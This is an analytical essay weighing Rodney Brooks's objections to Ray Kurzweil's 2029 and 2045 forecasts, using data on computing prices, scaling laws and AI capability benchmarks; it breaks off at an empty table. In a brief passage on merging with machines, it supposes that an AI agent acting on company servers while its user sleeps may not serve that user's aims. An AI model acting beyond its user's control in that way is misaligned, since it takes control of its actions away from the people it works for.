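# Rodney Brooks's criticism of Ray Kurzweil's exponential forecasts of AI

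## What Kurzweil predicts and what Brooks accepts

Ray Kurzweil, an American inventor and futurist, has said since 1999 that machines will reach human-level intelligence by 2029. He also forecasts a "singularity" in 2045, when machine intelligence will so far exceed human intelligence that nobody can foresee what follows. Rodney Brooks, an Australian-born roboticist who ran MIT's artificial intelligence laboratory from 1997 to 2007, thinks both dates are far too early. He argues that belief in the singularity comes largely from *exponentialism*, his word for assuming that a technology will keep improving by a constant multiple because it, or something related, has done so before.

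Brooks and Kurzweil have argued in print since 2002, but they agree on a good deal, including claims that many of Kurzweil's other critics reject.

### Two careers

Brooks joined the MIT faculty in 1984, when roboticists mostly programmed their machines from the top down, which worked only if the programmer completely controlled the robot's surroundings. He built robots out of simple programs that ran in parallel, each linking sensor readings to a behaviour. Brooks recalls that two referees advised against publishing his paper on the design, but the journal's editor printed it anyway. His design led to Genghis, a six-legged walking robot, and later to the Roomba vacuum cleaner, as Baker recounts in *Not Quite HAL 9000, But It Vacuums* (2008). Brooks co-founded iRobot, the company behind the Roomba, which had sold more than 12 million home robots by the time of *The Pransky interview* (2015).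 His official biography, MIT CSAIL's *Rodney Brooks*, lists two later companies: Rethink Robotics, which closed in 2018, and Robust AI, where he is chief technology officer.

Kurzweil first came to public notice in 1965, when he appeared on American television playing a piano piece composed by a computer he had built. He later developed reading machines, synthesizers and, according to BBC Science Focus' *Here's how strange 2050 will be*, the first commercial large-vocabulary speech recognition software. He made his forecasts in several books, chiefly *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) and *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024). When the last one came out, his title at Google was "principal researcher and AI visionary", according to PC Gamer's *Google's AI visionary says we'll expand intelligence a millionfold by 2045*.

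Both men have something to gain from being right. Brooks's companies have sold robots that do a narrow job, and he benefits if customers and investors prefer those to the promise of a general-purpose machine. Kurzweil works at one of the largest developers of AI. In September 2026 he also became "product and vision advisor" to Subsense (2026), a start-up working on a brain–computer interface, a device that passes signals between a brain and a computer. Oreskovic reports in *AI visionary Ray Kurzweil is joining a Silicon Valley startup* (2026) that Subsense wants to make one from nanoparticles that the user would snort, with no surgery. Kurzweil predicted long before this that people would merge with machines, but he now has a stake in that prediction.

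### From cheap computing to 2029 and 2045

Kurzweil bases his forecasts on what he calls the law of accelerating returns, under which information technologies improve exponentially and a new technology takes over when an old one reaches its limits. He tracks price-performance most closely, meaning the amount of computation that a fixed sum of money buys. He applies the law very widely because, as he told Fortune for an older profile, "everything is ultimately becoming information technology". On this view, once biologists can read DNA as data, medicine should speed up as computing did. He often cites the project to sequence the human genome. After seven years the researchers had finished 1% of it and critics wrote them off, but at 1% they were only seven doublings from finishing.

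Kurzweil explained how he derived his predicted date when he debated machine consciousness with the Yale computer scientist David Gelernter at MIT in December 2006. Brooks moderated and kept time. According to the transcript, MIT CSAIL's *Gelernter, Kurzweil debate machine consciousness* (2006), Kurzweil started with the size of the brain that machines would have to match, which has about 100 trillion connections, all computing at once.

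Estimates of the brain's computing capacity vary. In Zorpette and Horgan's *The Singularity* (2008), a special report in the engineering magazine *IEEE Spectrum*, the science journalist John Horgan multiplied a quadrillion synapses by ten signals a second to get 10<sup>16</sup> operations per second. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave a range of 10<sup>16</sup> to 10<sup>18</sup> in IEEE Spectrum's *Human-Level AI Is Right Around the Corner—or Hundreds of Years Away* (2017). If computing power doubles every year, this difference hardly matters, because a hundredfold error shifts the forecast by less than seven years. But Horgan reports that the neurobiologist Steven Rose suspects that genetic and hormonal processes compute too, and that the brain's capacity may be many orders of magnitude higher than the usual figure. If it were a million times higher, the forecast would move back by about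 twenty years.

Kurzweil turned next to the falling price of computation. He told the MIT audience that information technology was doubling every year in price-performance, capacity and bandwidth, and that thirty more doublings would bring machines up to the task by around 2030. But thirty yearly doublings from 2006 would end in 2036, not 2030, and would multiply performance by about a billion. The 24 doublings possible by 2030 would multiply it by about 17 million. He may have had a faster rate in mind. The six-year difference is small compared with the gap between him and Brooks, but the date seems more exact than his reasoning supports.

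Kurzweil proposed to develop the software for this hardware by studying the brain. Researchers had modelled about twenty brain regions by 2006. He expected models of all the several hundred regions within twenty years, because the resolution of brain scans and the volume of data on the brain were also doubling every year. He thought the brain's design had to be of manageable size, since the genome that specifies it holds 800 million bytes, or 30 to 50 million after compression. The approach had already worked in speech recognition, which improved sharply when engineers copied the early stages of the brain's processing of sound.

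Those twenty years ended in 2026. According to TIME, Kurzweil now cites ChatGPT as a sign that human-level AI is close, but its developers built it by training a large neural network on text, not by modelling the brain region by region. His date could therefore turn out to be right even though a step in his reasoning was wrong.

Kurzweil expects people to merge with their machines between 2029 and 2045. He told WNYC Studios that in the 2030s nanobots, which are microscopic robots, would work inside the brain, and that the nonbiological part of human intelligence would come to predominate. He said the intelligence of the whole human–machine civilisation would grow a billionfold by 2045. In PC Gamer's account of a 2024 interview, he predicted a millionfold increase by the same date. He may have been measuring different things, but the two figures differ by a factor of a thousand, which is equivalent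 to ten years of yearly doubling.

Kurzweil has never changed his dates. In 2013 he told O'Keefe, for *Can we reverse-engineer the brain?*, that he had "consistently said 2029", and after *The Singularity Is Nearer* came out he told the radio programme Science Friday that he was keeping both 2029 and 2045. He added that human-level AI would probably come sooner, and BBC Science Focus quotes him calling 2029 "a conservative view". On the *Moonshots* podcast, quoted in TeamDay's *Ray Kurzweil 2029 AGI Prediction*, he said that people would see things resembling human-level AI in 2026 but would not be convinced. Expert opinion has moved towards him. By his own account, AI researchers at a Stanford conference on his 1999 book expected human-level AI to take a century or more, and by 2006 a poll at another conference gave fifty years.

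Kurzweil has been more consistent about the date, 2029, than about what he expects to happen then. At MIT, he predicted a machine that could pass the Turing test by talking so well that a judge could not tell it from a person, and he thought this would take a command of human emotion. In more recent interviews, he predicts artificial general intelligence (AGI), which matches people across a wide range of mental tasks. A machine could pass the Turing test without being AGI.

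### What Brooks accepts

Brooks (2017), in an essay on mistaken predictions about AI, wrote that human-level AI is of course possible in principle, and that he would not have gone into the field otherwise. In an interview for Salon's *Flesh, robots and God* (2002), he called people "fundamentally machines", made of biomolecules that interact by rules, and saw no reason in principle why a machine of silicon and steel could not have emotions. But he also told Salon that people may not be clever enough to build such machines, just as a raccoon is good with its paws but nobody thinks it clever enough to build a robot raccoon.

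Kurzweil noticed how much they shared. When Brooks's book *Flesh and Machines* appeared, Kurzweil (2002), in *Review of Flesh and Machines*, went through its replies to four well-known critics of AI and endorsed every one:

- The philosopher John Searle imagined a man who answers questions in Chinese by following written rules, and concluded that following rules is not understanding. Kurzweil thought Brooks had refuted him effectively.
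- The physicist Roger Penrose traced consciousness to quantum effects in tiny structures inside neurons. Brooks answered that no evidence supports this, and Kurzweil added that engineers could use the same effects in machines if it were true.
- The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus had listed things computers could not do in principle. Brooks pointed out that many of the claims had since failed.
- Jaron Lanier, a pioneer of virtual reality, called AI an intellectual mistake. Brooks replied that this did not follow from Lanier's premise.

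In the review, Brooks also accepted that computers would match the brain's computing power within a couple of decades, but he objected that Kurzweil had no recipe for the software and neglected the body. He suspected that living things depend on a principle biologists have yet to find, which he called "the juice".

The 2006 debate was instead about whether software could be conscious. Gelernter argued that it could not, because a person could carry out any program by hand without creating a new consciousness. Kurzweil replied that people who find this persuasive are picturing programs nothing like a system with 100 trillion connections working in parallel. He regarded consciousness as an emergent property of complex systems, whatever their material, but conceded that no instrument could ever detect it. Brooks, as moderator, took no side, but in his opening remarks he treated intelligent programs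 as fairly certain and left open only whether they would be conscious or "zombies".

### Merging with the machines

Brooks and Kurzweil give nearly the same answer to whether robots will take over. Reporters asked Brooks this so often that he wrote *People are Morphing into Machines* (2000) in reply. He argued that robots would never take over from people because there would be no purely biological people left to take over from. Thousands of people already had cochlear implants, which feed sound to the nervous system electronically, and a colleague who had lost both legs was walking on prototype robotic legs from the knees down. Brooks expected that examiners would soon have to stop children from switching on their Internet implants during tests, and that not long afterwards a child without one would have little chance. He thought these "robot-people" would stay ahead of pure robots.

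Brooks developed the argument in *I, Rodney Brooks, am a robot* (2008), his essay for the special report to which Horgan also contributed. He predicted that machines would become more intelligent generation by generation, with no sudden leap, so the singularity would be a period, not an event. He had already made this point in his keynote at the 2007 Singularity Summit, which IEET covered in *Impressions from the Singularity Summit 2007*. He expected people to adopt new sensors and prostheses as machines improved, and therefore thought that people and robots would merge before any standalone superhuman intelligence appeared. There would be no separate "us" to overthrow, and people would always keep their lead because they would put the machines' technology into their own heads and bodies.

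When IEEE Spectrum asked Kurzweil in 2017 whether human-level AI gave him any qualms, he answered that the best way to keep AI safe and beneficial is "to essentially merge with it". He said it is "not a critical issue" whether the machines are inside or outside the body, but that they will end up inside because miniaturisation is another exponential trend. His essay *We Are Becoming Cyborgs* starts from much the same evidence that Brooks uses, artificial joints and cochlear implants, and concludes that people will become more nonbiological than biological.

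Brooks and Kurzweil disagree about how far this will go. Brooks expects people to adopt prostheses one at a time, with choices to make at every step, while Kurzweil expects nanobots throughout the brain, minds that run as software and an end to death from ageing. Gefen (2026), in *'By 2032, we will defeat aging'*, reports that Kurzweil, now 78, expects "longevity escape velocity" in about 2032, after which medicine would add at least a year of healthy life for every year that passes. Gefen notes that most of the research is still limited to cell studies, animal trials or preliminary work in people.

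Brooks told Salon that copying a mind into a machine might be out of reach for three or four hundred years. In 2017 he supported a similar guess with the example of the worm *C. elegans*. Biologists had known the complete wiring of its 302 neurons for about thirty years, but the project to simulate the animal was not yet half finished. A human brain has some 100 billion neurons. As for Kurzweil's hope of living indefinitely, Brooks told IEEE Spectrum that he would die within a few decades like everybody else.

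In the same year Brooks compared belief in the singularity to religion. He wrote that some believers hope to gain eternal life by uploading their minds, without needing a supernatural God, and called this "Techno religion!" He added that followers of "one particular Singularity prophet" expect the day of salvation in 2029. Brooks doesn't name the prophet, but the year is plainly Kurzweil's. It is the wrong date, however, because Kurzweil predicts human-level AI in 2029 and the singularity in 2045. The comparison to religion was common by then. Horgan had called the singularity "the rapture for nerds" in 2008.

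This argument gives a reason someone might want the forecast to be true, but that has no bearing on whether it is. Brooks makes a better argument later in his essay. When a technology is far enough in the future, nobody knows its limits, so its advocates can credit it with any power and no evidence can refute them. This is a fair objection to much of what people say about life after 2045. It doesn't apply to forecasts such as 2032 for ageing or 2029 for AI, which anyone can check when the year comes.

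The philosopher Susan Schneider objects to merger on other grounds. In a passage that Fortune reprinted in *Will AI ever attain consciousness?* (2026), she argues that after enough changes, the person who remains may not be you. Her worry applies most strongly to Kurzweil's version, since someone who gets a cochlear implant is plainly still the same person.

### Brain implants against AI in 2026

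The merger argument depends on people staying ahead of standalone machines. For that to happen, the technology has to reach human bodies about as fast as it reaches those machines and improve people by about as much.

Brooks has himself made dated predictions about implants. In *Toward a Brain-Internet Link* (MIT Technology Review, 2003), he wrote that by 2020 ordinary people might be as comfortable with a wireless Internet implant in the head as they were then with laser eye surgery. He also expected visual implants to help the blind by 2010 as much as cochlear implants were already helping the deaf. Neither happened. He hedged the 2020 date with "might", but said he was confident that such implants would come. He based this on early experiments, ageing baby boomers and military money, expecting steady progress from demonstration to mass use. He criticises other forecasters for the same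 kind of inference.

By late 2026, brain implants had begun to move from the laboratory into medical treatment, in small numbers. About 120 people in China had carried one for more than a month, according to *中国脑机接口植入患者人数已达120人* (2026), from the Chinese trade site 科技区角. In March, Chinese regulators approved the first invasive device to go on sale anywhere. It reads brain signals to work an air-driven glove for people with spinal cord injuries in the neck, and by November doctors had written twelve prescriptions for it. In the United States, Elon Musk's company Neuralink had implanted its device in more than 30 people. In November it won permission for a pivotal trial, a late-stage trial that can support an application for approval, but the implant remains investigational, as Silverman explains in *Elon Musk's Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain* (2026).

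Synchron, a rival company, reaches the brain through a vein in the neck, without opening the skull. Ten people have received its first device. 虎嗅网 reports in *Synchron因第二代Stentrode引线性能问题暂停美澳加多中心临床试验患者入组* (2026) that the company stopped enrolling patients for its second device on 12 November because of trouble with the lead that connects the electrodes to the electronics. *Clinical safety assessment of implanted brain-computer interfaces* (Tu, 2026) reviewed the safety record of such devices and found the evidence fragmented and the patient groups small.

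These devices partly restore abilities lost to injury or disease, such as gripping or using a computer, but none of them makes a healthy person more intelligent. Standalone AI doesn't require surgery, so a developer can release a new model to everyone with a phone on the same day. Kahn (2026) reports in *Welcome to the singularity* that Silicon Valley's leaders believe AI now drives change faster than people can keep up with it.

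Kurzweil could cite the genome project in reply, since anything that keeps doubling looks negligible until shortly before it is finished. The Chinese, Neuralink and Synchron figures add up to roughly 160 people. If that number doubled every year, it would reach about 1,300 in 2029, when he expects human-level AI, and about 80 million in 2045, or one person in a hundred. Neuralink's count grew more slowly than that, from 21 in January 2026 to just over 30 in November. An interface that needs no surgery, like the one Subsense hopes to make, might spread much faster if it works. Even so, on Kurzweil's timetable, nearly everybody will still have no implant when human-level AI arrives.

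His better reply is that implants don't matter, because people already think with machines outside their bodies. In November 2026 he told Fortune that putting language into a machine is "a way of us expanding who we are". The novelist and mathematician Vernor Vinge had said something similar in the 2008 special report: a trained person with a good computer "can look very smart indeed". This is a reasonable description of how people work today, but it is much weaker as a safety strategy. Merger sounds safe because a device that has become part of someone's thinking would presumably serve that person's aims. An AI agent that runs on a company's servers and acts while its user is asleep may not, and calling it an extension of the user gives the user no more control over it.

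Brooks can reply that implants still have plenty of time to improve. In 2008 he doubted that truly human-like AI would arrive before 2030, and by 2017 he thought it was well over a century away. He also told Salon that people will build robots one generation after another and put controls on any they find "uppity", a safeguard that requires no implants. Both replies depend on AI advancing slowly, which would give people time to merge with it and take many other precautions. If it advances as fast as Kurzweil expects, implants at their present pace will come too late to protect anyone.

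## Does past exponential growth justify the forecast?

Brooks made his main case against exponential forecasts in a 2017 essay on mistaken predictions about AI. He posted it on his blog in September and published a version in MIT Technology Review in October as *The Seven Deadly Sins of AI Predictions*. The seven errors are misjudging a technology's short-run and long-run effects, treating future technology as magic, mistaking performance at one task for general competence, using words such as "learn" that cover many different things, assuming that exponential growth will continue, imagining Hollywood scenarios in which only one thing changes, and expecting new technology to spread faster than it does. Brooks thinks the fifth error mainly affects predictions about the singularity.

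He doesn't name Kurzweil in his passage on exponentials, but the reasoning he attacks there is close to Kurzweil's. It has four steps:

1. Computing has improved exponentially for decades.
2. It will go on doing so.
3. AI's abilities rise with the computing power available.
4. So human-level AI will arrive on a date that anyone can calculate.

Brooks accepts step 1 but gives three reasons why an exponential forecast can fail. The trend may reach a physical limit, or customers may stop wanting more, and either would invalidate step 2. Or the process may never have been exponential, which Brooks thinks is true of AI research. That would invalidate step 3.

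### Why Moore's law lasted

In 1965, Gordon Moore used four data points to predict that the number of components on a chip would double every year for the next ten years. The trend lasted fifty years, although the doubling time lengthened from one year to more than two.

Brooks attributes this to how digital circuits store information. A circuit only has to detect whether an electrical charge is present, so engineers can repeatedly halve the number of electrons without changing the result. Most engineering doesn't allow such reductions. A bridge built with half the steel, for example, would be weaker. The halving has to stop when so few electrons remain that quantum effects dominate, and Brooks thought silicon chips had reached that point by 2017.

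Brooks finds no such process behind AI research. Deep learning, which trains neural networks with many layers, took thirty years to succeed, and in his view nobody foresaw it. He calls it "an isolated event". He expects more such events, but knows of no law that determines how often they will happen.

### What happened to the iPod

When Brooks ran his laboratory at MIT, he used the iPod to show sponsors how fast technology was changing. For about $400, a customer got 10 GB of storage in 2003, 20 GB in 2004, and twice as much each year until 2007, when it reached 160 GB. Ten more yearly doublings would have given 160 × 2<sup>10</sup> = 163,840 GB in 2017. The best iPhone that year had 256 GB and cost more than $400. Brooks concludes that the trend collapsed once an iPod could hold any reasonable person's music, because customers stopped asking for more.

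His figures slightly overstate the growth rate. Apple (2003) was already selling a 20 GB model for $399 in September 2003, and Apple (2007) charged $349 for a 160 GB model. At those prices, storage per dollar rose about ninefold in four years, doubling every 15 months rather than every 12.

A more serious problem is that the iPod example shows how much storage people bought, while Kurzweil's law is about price-performance. Storage could keep getting cheaper after people had as much as they wanted, so testing the law requires looking at prices.

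Flash memory, the kind in phones, got cheaper very quickly at first and then more slowly. *Market Trends* (Unsworth, 2005) put the average price of a 1 GB flash drive at $214 in 2003 and $88 in 2004. For flash chips, *All-Flash Array Economics* (Robb, 2017) gives prices per gigabyte of $8.00 in 2007, 71 cents in 2012 and about 30 cents in 2017. That is a 27-fold fall in ten years. If the price had halved every year, it would have fallen 1,024-fold. It halved about every 17 months in the first half of the decade and about every four years in the second.

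However, the 160 GB iPod used a hard drive (Low End Mac, *iPod classic late 2007*). According to Robb, large, slow hard drives cost only 2 or 3 cents per gigabyte in 2017. The table compares what $400 would have bought that year.

| Basis | Storage for $400 in 2017 |
|---|---|
| Brooks's iPod series, doubled every year | 163,840 GB |
| Large hard drives | 13,000 to 20,000 GB |
| Flash chips | 1,300 GB |
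| Top iPhone (which cost more than $400) | 256 GB |

Weak demand therefore explains only part of the shortfall. A customer who wanted as much storage as possible could have bought far more than 256 GB, but only about a tenth of what the trend predicted, and it wouldn't have fitted in a pocket. Prices were also falling more slowly, both for storage and for DRAM, a computer's main memory. AI Impacts (2015) found that the price of the cheapest storage had fallen tenfold every 4.6 years over the long run, but had hardly fallen since 2011. AI Impacts' *Trends in DRAM price per gigabyte* reports that the price of DRAM fell tenfold every five years from 1957 to 2020, but that at the rate since 2010, a tenfold drop would take about 14 years.

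This is worse for Kurzweil than the conclusion Brooks drew. Kurzweil counted both kinds of memory among the technologies that obey his law, and in Edge's *What's Your Law?* (2004) he put the growth in price-performance at "roughly doubling every year". If it doubled every two years instead, roughly the rate at which flash improved between 2007 and 2017, the thirty doublings he described at MIT would take sixty years, not thirty. Processors may have improved faster than memory, so this doesn't refute his date, but nobody can simply assume a yearly doubling.

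Brooks had once been just as confident. In MIT Technology Review's *The Other Exponentials* (2004), he calculated that if storage kept doubling, people would carry 20 petabytes, or 20 million gigabytes, in their pockets twenty years later. He thought a teenager could probably fit every film ever made on a $400 iPod. He noticed that an iPod could already hold the average listener's whole music collection, but he expected collections to grow along with storage. So he had considered the explanation he gave in 2017 and dismissed it. This supports his warning about how tempting exponentials are, and suggests that even an expert can't easily predict when demand will run out.

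### Kurzweil's chain of S-curves

Kurzweil had answered the point about physical limits long before Brooks made it. *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (Kurzweil, 2001) predicted that Moore's law would end by 2019, when transistor features would be only a few atoms wide. He agreed that any single technology follows an S-curve, in which growth looks exponential and then levels off. But under his law of accelerating returns, one S-curve follows another, and overall growth remains exponential.

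Kurzweil's evidence for exponential growth was a chart of 49 calculators and computers from across the twentieth century, showing how much computing speed $1,000 bought. The machines used five successive technologies: electromechanical parts, relays, vacuum tubes, separate transistors and integrated circuits. He estimated that the speed $1,000 bought doubled every three years before 1950, every two years by the 1960s and every year by 2001.

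He also offered a mathematical model. Let *V* be the computing power that a fixed sum buys and *W* the world's knowledge of how to build computers. Kurzweil assumes that *V* is proportional to *W*. He also assumes that *W* grows at a rate proportional to *V*, because engineers use today's computers to design tomorrow's. Together these give

d*W*/d*t* = *kW*,

and the solution is exponential growth. If spending on computing also rises exponentially, growth is faster still.

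The model gives this result only because Kurzweil assumes that progress never gets harder. If knowledge instead grew at a rate proportional to the square root of *W*, then *W* would rise with the square of time, and each doubling would take longer than the one before. The model can't be used to determine which assumption is right, so the case for the law depends on the historical chart. That chart shows only four shifts from one technology to the next, and nothing guarantees that a successor will be ready when needed.

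Flash memory has since gone through such a handover. Kurzweil expected the sixth technology to be three-dimensional circuits, and by 2017 flash makers were stacking memory cells vertically. They found this difficult, and Robb's source expected prices to stay flat until they mastered it. By late 2022, flash cost about 3 cents per gigabyte on the spot market, where companies sell surplus stock, according to TechTarget's *How to purchase SSDs during a NAND flash price drop*. That was a tenth of the 2017 price, though a glut explains part of the fall.

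Kurzweil correctly predicted which approach memory engineers would turn to next, and prices did start falling again, but unevenly. eWeek's *NAND Flash Memory Prices to Fall, Report Says* describes an earlier reversal, when prices rose after 2008 because factories couldn't keep up with demand. Over the fifteen years to 2022, the price halved roughly every two years.

Brooks (2026) returned to the subject on 8 November in *Does until it doesn’t and doesn’t until it does*, which compares AI with steam power. Mine owners first used steam engines at scale in 1712, to pump out water. More than fifty years later, a much more efficient engine could drive a factory. Steamships were crossing oceans at a profit by about 1838, and the steam turbine followed in 1884. Around 1900, steam stopped being the best answer to new problems. Petrol engines replaced it in cars, and it was unsuitable for aeroplanes,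 although most power stations that burn fuel still use it.

Brooks accepts that neural networks and reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding it, are having "tremendous success after success". But he thinks they too may stall, and says nobody knows when.

Kurzweil could agree with nearly all of this. Steam power was a chain of improvements that lasted almost two centuries, and other engines took over when those improvements stopped. His timing is harder to defend, because Brooks argues that every new technology needs decades of work before it is practical. If neural networks stalled in 2027 and their successor took thirty years, Kurzweil's date of 2029 would be wrong even if progress eventually resumed. But the history of steam gives no reason to expect a stall in 2027 rather than 2047. Brooks admits that he doesn't know how far current methods can go. That leaves 2029 possible,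 which is hard to reconcile with his view in 2017 that human-level AI was well over a century away.

### Is there a law of AI progress?

Less than three years after Brooks wrote that AI had no law, researchers at OpenAI found something like one. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained language models of many sizes and measured their loss, a score for how badly a model predicts the next piece of text. When they chose the model's size well, the loss *L* fell with the amount of computing *C* roughly as

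*L* ∝ *C*<sup>−0.05</sup>.

Each doubling of computing cut the loss by about 3.4%. Some of the trends they found held over more than seven orders of magnitude.

In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues at DeepMind found that developers with more computing should increase a model's size and the amount of training text in equal proportion. This corrected the OpenAI group's earlier advice to put most of any extra computing into larger models. DeepMind's model Chinchilla outperformed a model four times its size that had used the same amount of computing, because Chinchilla was trained on about four times as much text. The group's formula also includes a minimum loss that remains however much computing a developer uses.

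Brooks's claim therefore needs amending. He was right that breakthroughs follow no timetable, but within a single method, multiplying the amount of computing by a fixed factor has brought a predictable improvement. Moore's law had a basis in physics, but this pattern comes from experimental results, and a better training recipe changed it a little over two years later. It also describes only how well models predict text, and we can't infer from a lower loss which jobs a model can do.

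Scaling laws make progress expensive, because each equal step requires several times more computing than the last. So far, developers have supplied it:

- The computing used to train notable models doubles about every five months, according to Stanford's 2025 AI Index, as reported in Space War's *Training compute for notable AI models is doubling roughly every five months* (2026).
- The total capacity of the world's AI chips has doubled every seven months since 2022. This estimate comes from Emberson, in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*, for the research group Epoch AI.
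- The capacity added each quarter has doubled every nine months since 2024, more slowly than in 2023, as Epoch's Josh You found in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*.

All of these are faster than Moore's law, but much of the growth comes from higher spending, not cheaper computing. Josh You, in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, estimates that Anthropic spent $433 million on computing in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. OpenAI's spending is tripling every year. Three more years of fourfold growth would raise Anthropic's annual spending from about $40 billion to about $2.6 trillion. Kurzweil's model allows for rising spending, but no company can keep multiplying its budget like this for long. Brooks's warning about demand applies here because the trend will last only while customers and investors keep paying.

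The evidence on price is better for Kurzweil. Stewart (2026) reports in *The Epoch Brief* for October that the price of a given level of AI performance is falling faster than the price of any earlier transformative technology. Better chips don't account for all of the recent gains. Li finds in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold, while raw computing capacity grew only 2.6-fold.

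### Measuring what AI can do

AI ability is harder to graph than computing power. Scores on a single test, such as Epoch's set of difficult mathematics problems, FrontierMath, can't exceed 100%, so their graph must level off even if the models keep improving.

Epoch's Capabilities Index avoids this ceiling by combining many tests. In November, Claude Fable 5.2 scored a record 174. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) say in that month's *The Epoch Brief* that this is above the earlier trend for reasoning models. An overall score can hide uneven abilities. For example, GPT-6 Astra scored 166 overall, but Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives it 170 for mathematics and 164 for software. The index also has no natural unit, so it can show that progress has sped up but not how many doublings remain before human-level AI.

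METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, measures their progress in hours. A model's "time horizon" is how long a human expert would need for tasks that the model completes about half the time. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (Greenblatt, 2025) put the horizon's doubling time at about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted a horizon of about 24 hours by the end of the year. Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours within weeks, and *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) called the forecast much too conservative.

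The uncertainty is large, however. METR's 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, because the test had become nearly too easy for the model and included few tasks that long. The top is more than three and a half doublings above the bottom, or 16 to 25 months of progress at the rates Greenblatt gives. Newer models have made the problem worse. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues warned in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that these abilities were also getting harder to measure.

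These figures allow the kind of calculation that Brooks distrusts. If the horizon doubles every 135 to 210 days, starting from Opus 4.6 in February 2026, it would reach a working year, about 2,000 hours, between late 2028 and mid-2030. Uncertainty in the starting point widens the range to between late 2027 and early 2031, and Kurzweil's date of 2029 is well inside it.

But METR's tasks are tidier than most work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared projected horizons with the tasks that AI completes inside AI companies, using an 80% success rate. The projections were 33 times too long for OpenAI and 41 times too long for Google. A 33-fold gap is about five doublings, which would add two or three years to the calculation. It could add more, since Naam found that the gap widened between June and October. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*,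 Hong (2026) tried six models on Epoch's own work, and none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

The choice of target is just as uncertain. A model that can finish a year-long software project might still lack abilities that most people have, and no point on METR's graph marks human-level AI. But errors of this size move the date by years, not by a century. Human-level AI would be as far off as Brooks thought in 2017 only if the trend slowed drastically, stopped, or measured the wrong abilities, and fitting a curve to past results can't rule out any of these.

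## Why more computing power may not bring human-level AI or rapid change

Brooks has doubted since 2002 that more computing power is what machines need to reach human-level intelligence. If he is right, computing power could grow exactly as Kurzweil expects without bringing human-level AI in 2029. He also argues that even very capable AI would need decades to change the economy, because businesses adopt new technology slowly.

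### Software, hormones and bodies

In *Flesh and Machines*, Brooks objected that Kurzweil had no method for creating the software of intelligence and neglected the body. According to Kurzweil's review, Brooks also thought Kurzweil had overlooked the "bath of neurotransmitters and hormones" in which the brain works.

Kurzweil replied to each objection. He expected the software to come from reverse-engineering the brain. He thought scientists already knew some of the brain's principles, such as self-organisation and massive parallelism, and would find the rest the same way, including whatever Brooks called "the juice". He expected hormones and neurotransmitters to be easier to model than nerve cells because they carry much less information. He also argued that engineers can build a body, as Brooks should know from his work as a roboticist, and that a virtual body in a virtual world might do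 as well.

Kurzweil also complained that Brooks had given 2020 as Kurzweil's date for the singularity. The complaint is in the review's last paragraph, which is missing from the copy in Kurzweil's official archive. Brooks's 2017 essay also gave the wrong date.

The reply about hormones is too simple. A hormone level is a single number and easy to represent, but a modeller also has to know what it does to billions of cells. In Zorpette and Horgan's 2008 special report, the neuroscientists Christof Koch and Giulio Tononi pointed out that people are conscious only while certain chemicals constantly bathe part of the brain. But Koch and Tononi support Kurzweil on the body. Dreaming people are conscious despite having almost no contact with their surroundings, so a conscious machine might not need such contact either. Koch and Tononi left open whether the machine would need some contact early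 in its development, as a child may.

Kurzweil's plan was to copy the human brain, but in 2017 researchers had still not finished simulating the much smaller brain of the worm *C. elegans*. Brooks noted that hundreds of people had worked on understanding the worm, which has only 7,000 connections between its neurons. A robot running the worm's wiring is some way short of a full simulation, but a reader who claimed to have co-founded the simulation project replied under Brooks's essay that one already showed many of the worm's behaviours.

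Researchers had the complete wiring diagram of the worm's 302 neurons and far more computing power than they needed to simulate them, but they still couldn't reproduce its behavior. A human brain has about 330 million times as many neurons. Kurzweil could answer, as he does about the genome, that this is only 28 doublings, but the work on the worm wasn't held up by a lack of computing power.

Other contributors to the 2008 report shared Brooks's doubt. The psychologist Steven Pinker wrote that processing power is not "a pixie dust" that solves every problem. Gordon Moore, whose law Kurzweil's forecasts extend, called himself a sceptic. He thought human development involved much more than intellect, and gave the use of the fingers as an example.

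### What a good performance proves

Three of the errors that Brooks describes in his 2017 essay concern how people judge what a machine can do. His main example is a photograph of people playing Frisbee in a park. Anyone who can describe the photograph that way also knows what shape a Frisbee is, whether it is edible and whether a three-month-old baby can play. The image-labelling programs of 2017 could produce the right caption but could not answer any of these questions. Brooks says that people mistake performance for competence when they assume that a machine that does a task also knows everything else that a person who did it would know.

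The word "learn" makes it easier to overestimate what machines can do. Brooks calls it a "suitcase word", AI pioneer Marvin Minsky's term for a word with many meanings. People learn to use chopsticks, recall a tune and find their way around a city, probably by different mechanisms. When readers see a headline saying that a machine has learned something, they imagine that it learns as flexibly as a person. But in 2017, engineers had to prepare special data, special code and a custom learning structure for each new problem.

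The third error is to treat future technology as magic. Brooks imagines handing an iPhone to Isaac Newton, who could not have explained it. Newton wouldn't have guessed that it needed charging, and might have wondered whether it could turn lead into gold. Brooks thinks people who discuss superhuman AI are in Newton's position. They also tend to imagine it arriving in an otherwise unchanged world, as Hollywood films do. In *Blade Runner*, the hero calls an almost perfect artificial human from a pay phone.

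Brooks described the machines of 2017 accurately, but his description fits those of 2026 poorly. A current chatbot that accepts images can answer all his Frisbee questions, although nobody built it to know about Frisbees. Once trained, a single large model can also translate, summarise, write programs and discuss photographs. These abilities remove his main evidence that machine learning is narrow. His warning against inferring broad competence from a machine's performance still matters, because current models have weaknesses that people with the same strengths would not have.

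### How Brooks's date moved

Brooks has given several dates for human-level AI and for steps toward it. The dates in the table come from his contributions to Zorpette and Horgan's report and to IEEE Spectrum's 2017 survey, and from the predictions he published in January 2018. In *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, Brooks still listed the table's three predictions from 2018 as open in July 2026.

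| Year | What Brooks was predicting | His date |
|---|---|---|
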